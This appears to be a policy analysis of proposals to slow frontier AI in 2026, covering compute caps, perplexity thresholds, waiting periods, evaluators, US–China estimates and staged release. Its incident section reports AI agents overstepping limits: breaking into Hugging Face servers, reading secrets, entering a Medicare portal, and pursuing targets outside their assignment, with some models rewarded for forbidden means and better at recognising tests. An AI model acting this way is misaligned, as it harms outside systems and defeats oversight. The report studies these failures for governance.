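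The continued release of current products is also weak evidence against the delay, because the delay applied to development, not release. Anthropic's record on release is more mixed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays", but had kept updating Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had earlier held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei said in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

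Nobody outside Anthropic can audit the delay, as the sceptics say. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But thezvi warns in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Planners should therefore treat the delay as probably real, but not assume that anyone would notice if Anthropic ended it early.

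Share prices don't help much in judging how costly investors thought it was. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at that day's close.

Anthropic also seems unlikely to accept a much longer delay on its own. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the company will go beyond embedded evaluators only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. On that reading, Anthropic could accept a delay of six weeks but not one of a year.

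Both companies also call for limits that would apply to their rivals. Amodei wants them set in law. On the same day as his essay, OpenAI asked every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence if doing so meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI named no threshold, date or enforcer, so the statement commits the company to very little. OpenAI had earlier matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which is better evidence that one company's caution can lead another to follow. A much harder test would be whether a company matches a delay that hurts its business.

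### China's distance behind the United States

Both sides of the argument about slowing AI development in one country rely on estimates of America's lead. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that China was 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

The estimate starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk then adds what China gains by following, based on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on past progress. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on another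 model's answers.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, because distillation is only one way a follower saves effort. Chinese laboratories can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, or steal a model outright. If American companies slow down, their followers have less to copy.

The table uses these figures to estimate roughly how long China would need to catch up under two extreme assumptions. In one, China keeps its present pace even though there is less to copy. In the other, it can advance only as far as it would have without following American work.

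| American development | China keeps its present pace | China has to rely on its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months |
| Continues at half speed | 12 to 14 months | 26 to 28 months |

The first column probably understates the American lead, because China would have fewer new models to learn from during a pause. The second overstates it, because Chinese companies could keep learning from models already on sale. The table suggests that a six-week pause by every American company would shorten the lead by about six weeks at most. The risk of losing to China is therefore a weak argument against a six-week pause, though it is a strong one against the United States stopping alone for two years.

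The length of the US lead over China matters because people disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, the lead is too short by any plausible estimate, and the United States would need an agreement with China. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, but developers can slow down enough to manage the risk. ChinaTalk's figures support him only if a year or two of slower work would be enough.

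A limit on computing power could leave most of the American lead over China intact. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power corresponds to a 13-month lead, each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would therefore reduce their underlying lead from 13 months to just under ten. But the lead is already that short if China has twice as much computing power as the institute estimates, for example because the institute missed smuggled chips.

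ChinaTalk argues that delaying the release of finished models might not shrink the true American lead at all, because if American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The delay would do little to slow American development, but it would preserve the lead only if nearly every American company took part and kept its models from being stolen. A single company that released on schedule, as Google did in November, would give Chinese companies something to copy.

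### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The seven-month gap is an average over past models and may be too large for the newest ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that appeared in July, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch figure of about four months for the gap between open and closed models. That figure compares types of model, not countries, but Chinese companies make many of the best open models. If China is four months behind, the six to seven months in the table would fall to four.

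The gap may also be larger, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds about two months, which would make the gap about nine months, but its headline figure does not seem to include the extra two months.

The estimate for distillation is weaker still because it rests on scarce evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. New safeguards at American companies may provide a test. Anthropic says its safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation shortens China's lag by six months and these safeguards work, China should start to fall further behind even without an American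 slowdown. If it doesn't, either the copiers have found a way round the safeguards or China depends on American models less than ChinaTalk estimates.

Programming ability may be easier to copy than other skills. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but users still see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a copier can check code by running it. ChinaTalk finds that China is closest to the United States in programming and has copied the most there. Since AI research is largely programming, an average across skills may overstate the US lead in the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

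Finally, the calculation assumes that China does not change its effort. An American slowdown might persuade Beijing that the danger is real, or it might lead Beijing to spend more because it sees a chance to win. Data on past models can't show which is more likely.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September, after Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In its statement, China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold the next exchange by November.

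By the start of December, the talks had led to no public agreement on the pace of AI development. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline in his November essay. A day later, Lifland was still describing how the United States might negotiate a slowdown. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if China insists on racing.

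A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, for example if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks. But it would not show either government how fast the other's laboratories were advancing, and each would need to know that to slow down safely. American policy also sends China mixed signals. Amodei wants coordination on safety together with continued controls on chip exports, and Axios reports that the Trump administration has considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models. Export controls and sanctions protect the lead that would let American laboratories slow down briefly without falling behind, but they may also make Chinese officials less willing to join a slowdown.

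### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have voluntarily stopped promising work before. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a species of human gut bacteria. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The letter covered experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that added DNA from animal viruses.

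As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

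These biologists had much less to lose by waiting than an AI company does. A laboratory that held back risked losing credit for a discovery, but it had no product to sell and no shareholders. Genentech, the first company set up to use the technique commercially, was founded in April 1976, after the moratorium had ended. Most of the laboratories also depended on a few public funders, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should seek agreement on such rules early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

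The request was also narrow, since biologists could describe the dangerous experiments in a few lines, postpone them for seven months and carry on with their other work. They also expected to be able to breed weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Developers of general-purpose AI can't separate dangerous abilities from useful ones as easily, and nobody has an equally convincing way to contain a highly capable model.

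Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, so it was no better verified than the pauses of 2026. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was secretly building a programme to apply the new genetics to biological weapons. The case is therefore good evidence that researchers can hold back together when they lose little by waiting, but not that a state will hold back when it expects a military advantage.

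## How to slow the development of the most capable systems

A rule that slows AI development has to limit something measurable, and someone other than the developer has to measure it. The main proposals of 2026 differ most in the limit they set and who would enforce it.

### The proposals of 2026

In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed a letter. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) counts it among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposals. Dario Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

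On 30 November, Amodei turned this into an outline for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models, and the government can block release, training or internal use.
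3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A new, significantly more capable model may not help to improve later ones until a waiting period has passed.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In June, Amodei had asked only for a power to block deployment. The November version also covers models that a company uses only internally, for example to build its next model.

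OpenAI made two proposals. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI. Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

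| Proposal | What it limits | Number | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measurements | None yet | Developers, by agreement |
| Altman and Brockman | AI's ability relative to people's | None yet | Nobody named |
| Amodei, fourth principle | Use of new models to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | A federal agency |
| Amodei, fifth principle | Training and use of models above capability thresholds | Left to the agency | A federal agency |
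| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | A definition in words | A federal agency and the courts |

*OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) repeats Reuters' observation that Pachocki does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Amodei's plan includes an enforcer but no measure of capability, and thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, criticises Anthropic for failing to name one. The two companies' plans would therefore work better together than separately, since a federal agency could set limits using a measure like OpenAI's.

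Altman and Brockman's limit would be the hardest to apply. They say it could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. But if using an AI assistant counts as growth in human abilities, each new model would loosen the limit on the next. They also say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is easier to test.

### Limits on computing power

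A government could cap the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Inspectors would check compliance by counting chips and measuring electricity use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that today's frontier models take about 10^27 operations.

A training run of 10^27 operations is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, finishing the run in 90 days would take about 320,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw around 450 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, so an ordinary data centre could do it without attracting attention.

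The main weakness of a fixed cap on training operations is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency grows 3 to 10 times a year, as published estimates suggest, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 in two to four years. A fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. To prevent this, the government would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered small companies and university laboratories that inspectors could not easily find.

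A developer can also evade a cap on training by using more computing power to let the model reason for longer when it answers questions, so the cap would have to count that too. And because the cap applies regardless of what a model does, it would stop a huge weather model while allowing a small model that was good at designing pathogens. For these reasons, a cap works best for a few years and on only the largest training runs. According to Hot Air, Amodei prefers an agency that blocks training runs and deployments based on a model's capabilities.

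### Capability thresholds and perplexity

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, regardless of what went into making it. Developers or a regulator therefore need a test that keeps working as models improve. Pachocki believes models had largely saturated the usual benchmarks by the time of GPT-4, and he proposes going back to perplexity.

A language model reads a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came *i*-th, and the text has *N* tokens, then

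log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N),

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Take the sentence "The dog barked loudly", with each word as one token, and suppose the model gave the four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. The log-perplexity is ln(256)/4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. The model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

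OpenAI published its scores on part of its internal code that it had kept out of the training data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell. The middle column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
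| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | More major abilities expected, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Perplexity has a clear advantage over computing power as a measure because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient method. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a post on X that thezvi quotes, similarly argues that perplexity is a better measure than computing power alone because efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. A developer can also calculate perplexity on a newly trained model before teaching it to use tools or follow instructions. Pachocki is in a hurry partly because he thinks AI could help produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027.

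But people can't tell from the score what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator might set a first limit at 0.70 because OpenAI expects something new near that score, but it couldn't tell the public what the limit was preventing.

Perplexity also doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining. thezvi finds little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5 had already scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress, most of which came from teaching models to reason at length. The graph may be slightly inaccurate because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period.

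The same problem makes it hard to compare companies' models. Suppose a rival's model gives "The dog barked loudly" the same total probability of 1/256, but splits it into eight tokens. Its log-perplexity is ln(256)/8, or 0.69, and its perplexity is 2. It looks twice as good, although both models predicted the sentence equally well. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes this objection and adds that a good score at compressing text does not predict what an agent will do when it has access to other systems.

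A regulator could solve the token problem by dividing by the number of characters, but choosing the text is harder. OpenAI's rivals can't use its private code, and a model trained on more code of that kind would do better on it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists the differences in training and test data as a weakness. An agency could keep a collection of new text secret and run every company's model on it. But it would have to choose the mixture of prose, code and mathematics, and each company would want the mixture that made its model look furthest below the limit.

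For now, thezvi would settle for every company publishing its own series of perplexity scores, since changes within a family of models are informative even if scores aren't comparable between companies. That would be enough for a rule limiting each company's yearly improvement. But this rule would freeze the current ranking, so companies that are behind would probably refuse it. Perplexity works best as one of several measures, alongside direct tests of hacking, biology and AI research.

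### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a developer can finish a new model but can't use it to improve later ones until a fixed time has passed. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for any model that advances the frontier. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen it. Safety and security work would probably be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

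Suppose a company takes 45 days to build a model and needs each model's help to build the next. It can then build about 8 generations a year (365/45). Adding a wait of *w* days per generation reduces the number to 365/(45 + *w*). The table also shows results for slower and faster building.

| Wait | 180 days to build a model | 45 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 8.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 6.2 | 15.2 |
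| 60 days | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The strongest argument for requiring a 60-day wait before a new model can help build another is that the rule would have little effect now but would start to limit development just when AI began to improve itself quickly. The wait matters little if a model takes half a year to build, but a great deal if it takes ten days. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, the rule would allow only about six generations a year. People would also have two months to study each model before it helped build the next.

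Overlapping projects weaken the effect. A company with several teams can start a new model every 45 days without waiting for the last one, and still finish eight a year. Under a 60-day wait, each team would have to begin with help from the model three before its own, instead of the one just before. Fifteen days later, it could switch to the model two before. The wait therefore slows the process by which each improvement speeds up the next, but not progress from new ideas, better data and more chips.

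A company could get around the rule in several ways. It could divide a large improvement into small ones, so that no model was "significantly" more capable than the last. It could keep training one model indefinitely and claim it was unfinished. It could describe a project as safety research when the results also make models more capable. If it sold the new model during the wait, a rival could use that model to build its own, unless the rule also bound customers. A good statute would define the improvement that triggers the wait, add up small improvements, and start the wait when a model first becomes useful for research.

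### Proof of safety before a training run

One option is to require developers to show that a training run is safe before they start it. This is difficult because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers would have to base their case on evidence from smaller models, on their own defences against theft, and on their ability to monitor and stop the finished system.

When the risk is uncertain, whether a developer can proceed depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Under Amodei's second principle, the government can block a run that presents an unacceptable risk. If the evidence can't settle whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%, an agency might struggle to justify a block. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, the developer would have to wait in that case, because it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough. Amodei's fifth principle is closer to their proposal. According to Hot Air's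 summary, the agency would block models that are too capable for their safeguards, even without an imminent risk.

Tests alone can't provide strong proof. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model that does a million tasks a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. He therefore wants a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

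A developer can also write a persuasive document without making anything safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. Independent auditors who can reject a report would help, and so would requiring developers to state in advance which results would stop the run.

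If an agency took four months to review each run, it would delay a company by a year for every three models. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, but such a process takes time, and the agency would need to hire experts whom the companies can pay far more. Setting a deadline for reviews would limit the delay. Congress would then have to decide whether a run may proceed if the agency misses the deadline. The burden of proof would stay on the developer only if the run could not proceed.

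### Embedded evaluators

Waiting periods and capability thresholds are hard to enforce without embedded evaluators, though the evaluators don't slow development themselves. Amodei would model them on the supervisors that governments place in large banks. The evaluators could work for the government or for private organisations it licenses.

The need for outside checks is clearest with Anthropic's 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can monitor the wait, and that Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety work. The same doubt applies to its delayed training run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic may have finished training some models and be spending the time on the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that if the pause were a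 cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably reveal it.

Whistleblowers are a safeguard, but an evaluator with access to the company's computer logs can look for violations without waiting for one. Suppose 5% of the research jobs that use a new model during a waiting period are forbidden. An evaluator who checks 60 jobs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden job. If only 1% are forbidden, the evaluator must check about 300 for the same chance. This works only if the logs are complete and the evaluator can tell forbidden research from permitted research, so the company should have to record the purpose of each job before running it.

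To protect trade secrets, companies have so far limited what evaluators can see. But an evaluator could help enforce a rule without revealing those secrets, by publishing only whether the company had kept to the limit and giving the evidence to a regulator. The regulator would have to protect that evidence well, because an office holding the methods of every American developer would be an attractive target for spies.

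Evaluators can also become too close to the company they inspect. A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace a strict one. To prevent this, the government could assign evaluators, pay them from a fee on all frontier companies and move them between companies every year or two.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers of any Western government over general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict the model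 or withdraw it from the market. The Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run in another country, so these powers affect the release of models more than their development.

The American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must report critical incidents, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws and now thinks transparency is not enough. The laws give the public information about dangerous models but don't let officials block a training run.

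The White House accord of September is voluntary, so a company that ignored any standards set under it would be breaking a promise but not the law. Altman has said the companies agreed under the accord to establish standards for safer systems, and he proposes perplexity as a subject for those talks.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI development. Stanton reports that legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate. A bipartisan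 bill already exists, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* discusses it. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence.

A federal law could also weaken the existing rules if it stopped states from making their own. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), safety experts argue that his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar again calls for a ban.

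### Checking an agreement between countries

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes slowing China down separately by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, blocking remote access to data centres, and protecting American models from theft and copying. This might preserve an American lead for a while, but Lifland thinks that lead would be too short and wants an agreement with China.

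Each side would have to be able to check such an agreement, and Hot Air argues that no Chinese company would let Western auditors in, which is a serious objection to a shared waiting period. Nobody outside a data centre can see which model helped to write a piece of code. Measuring perplexity has the same problem, because a company has to provide the model before anyone can score it and could provide an older one.

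A limit on computing power is easier to check from outside a laboratory. Satellites can find large data centres and measure some of the heat they give off, and governments can trace shipments of chips from the few factories that make the best ones. Inspectors might need to visit only the largest sites, to confirm how many chips were there and whether they were running one large training job. They would count too few chips if some were smuggled or came from a factory they didn't know about. They would also undercount if a large run were spread over many small sites, though slow connections between the sites would make the run less efficient.

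The two governments could therefore begin with a high cap on computing power, although computing power is a crude measure of danger, and add tests of capability if they came to trust each other's inspectors. They would have to move quickly, because dangerous runs will become small enough to hide as training becomes more efficient, and a cap that inspectors can check today may be useless in a few years.

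### Who would write the rules

Some opponents think Anthropic wants regulation to hold back its competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that regulating companies with many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut others out. He also sees the regulator as a single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

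Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. That depends on where the threshold for a frontier model is set. Hot Air reproduces a claim that draft legislation from Anthropic sets it at 10^25 training operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. If so, the rules would reach companies far behind the frontier, and a small company would find the paperwork much harder to afford than Anthropic would. California reserves its strictest duties for companies with higher revenue, which is a simple way to protect small ones. Defining the frontier as a share of the largest recent training run would also protect them, and would keep the threshold from going out of date.

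Hot Air also alleges that the organisations likely to inspect AI companies share funders and personal ties with Anthropic. Some ties are to be expected in a field as small as AI safety, and they don't show that any particular evaluator is biased. But they are a good reason to have conflict-of-interest rules and to have government employees make the final decisions. Courts could review those decisions, which would partly answer Le Pogam's worry about unaccountable officials.

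Even if Anthropic would profit from the rules, as some suspect, that may not be a reason to reject them. Airlines with good safety records also benefit from rules that their careless rivals have to follow. The useful test is whether a rule would restrain Anthropic as much as its rivals. A waiting period would, since it applies to the company's best model, but a requirement to use auditors whom Anthropic had helped to train might restrain it less.

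### Progress saved up during a slowdown

A slowdown may only postpone progress if researchers keep preparing for its end. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its delay. Amodei says this research will recover some of the lost time, but by no means all.

Published estimates suggest that methods become 3 to 10 times more efficient each year, or about 13% to 30% more efficient every six weeks. A training run that starts six weeks late could therefore achieve as much as one with 13% to 30% more computing power would have achieved on the original date. Over a one-year pause, the same rates would produce a three- to tenfold improvement, and new chips would add to it. If every developer used all of that on the first day after the pause, the result would be the jump in progress that Nick Bostrom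 warned about.

This objection is strong against a long pause with a fixed end date, but weaker against a capability threshold, because a developer with better methods still can't pass the threshold until it has shown the required safeguards. Pachocki hopes for successive limits of this kind. They would have to be close together, because otherwise a developer with enough saved-up progress could pass one and reach the next within weeks. A waiting period also has no single end date, because it restarts with every new model.

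If safety research improves as fast as the methods that companies are saving up, even a slowdown that ends in a jump in capabilities could leave the world safer. Pachocki doubts that safety research will keep up, although he expects AI to help with it too. A law could improve the odds by requiring companies to use a set share of their computing power for safety during any slowdown. Evaluators could check that share in the same logs they use to enforce a waiting period.

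## How to release AI systems in stages

After training a model, a developer must decide who may use it and for what. In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a few vetted users, then widens access as evidence of safe use accumulates.

Starting with a small release limits the damage from rare faults, which a thousand tests can miss. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 uses. A trial of 30,000 uses would produce about three such mistakes and has a 95% chance of revealing the fault. If the developer started with 10 million uses a day, the system would make about 1,000 on the first day. A trial with no dangerous mistakes therefore justifies a larger trial, but not immediate access for everyone.

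### What a system should show before wider use

| Requirement | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on the actual task | Staff accept its work on a fresh sample of their own cases | The developer offers only benchmark scores |
| Security | Outside testers fail to take it over or get forbidden help from it | Nobody outside the company has tried |
| Staying within its authorised scope | It stops and reports when it can't finish a task | It looks for a way round the restriction |
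| Monitoring | Someone sees a forbidden action in time to stop it | Staff find the action in the logs weeks later |
| Withdrawal | The user can switch it off and carry on working | Nobody is left who can do the work |

A hospital could check a tool's reliability by running it for a few months without showing doctors its warnings, then comparing those warnings with what happened to patients. Such a trial might have exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis tool before anyone relied on it.

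Security is a matter of degree. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including stricter limits on suspicious accounts. But the calculation shows why developers also need to monitor for users who keep trying.

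To test whether models stay within their authorised scope, OpenAI gave them extremely hard tasks and placed tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, around a failure it already knew about. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits, so the company has to repeat such tests for every version.

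### The incidents of summer 2026

The worst failures of 2026 happened before release, while companies were training and testing models internally. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, in OpenAI's own systems.

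OpenAI had several chances to prevent this, but no one with the authority to stop the test did so. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the security team repaired an internal system that the agents had disrupted, and testing resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the repair did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

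The agents also persisted with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some training had rewarded models for getting answers by forbidden means. Developers should therefore reward a model for reporting that it can't do a task, and check that it still does so under pressure.

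In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw unpublished statistics and internal file names, and that the portal held no individual records. Much of the anger was about the delay in disclosure, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from government documents.

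| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at the responsible agency | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

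OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach by itself, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent has behaved well.

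The delay was avoidable. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. A reporting law could set such a deadline, counted from the first credible evidence of a breach rather than from the end of the investigation. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

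Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems during testing. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the danger was greatest inside the company, where a more capable model was running with weaker safeguards. Staged release should therefore begin with the developer's own use. The pauses after the incidents gave OpenAI and Anthropic time to strengthen their controls on internal use.

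### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software flaws to release to everyone. The company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

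The partners quickly found flaws in their own software, including more than 10,000 serious ones by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and found flaws there much faster than they were repaired.

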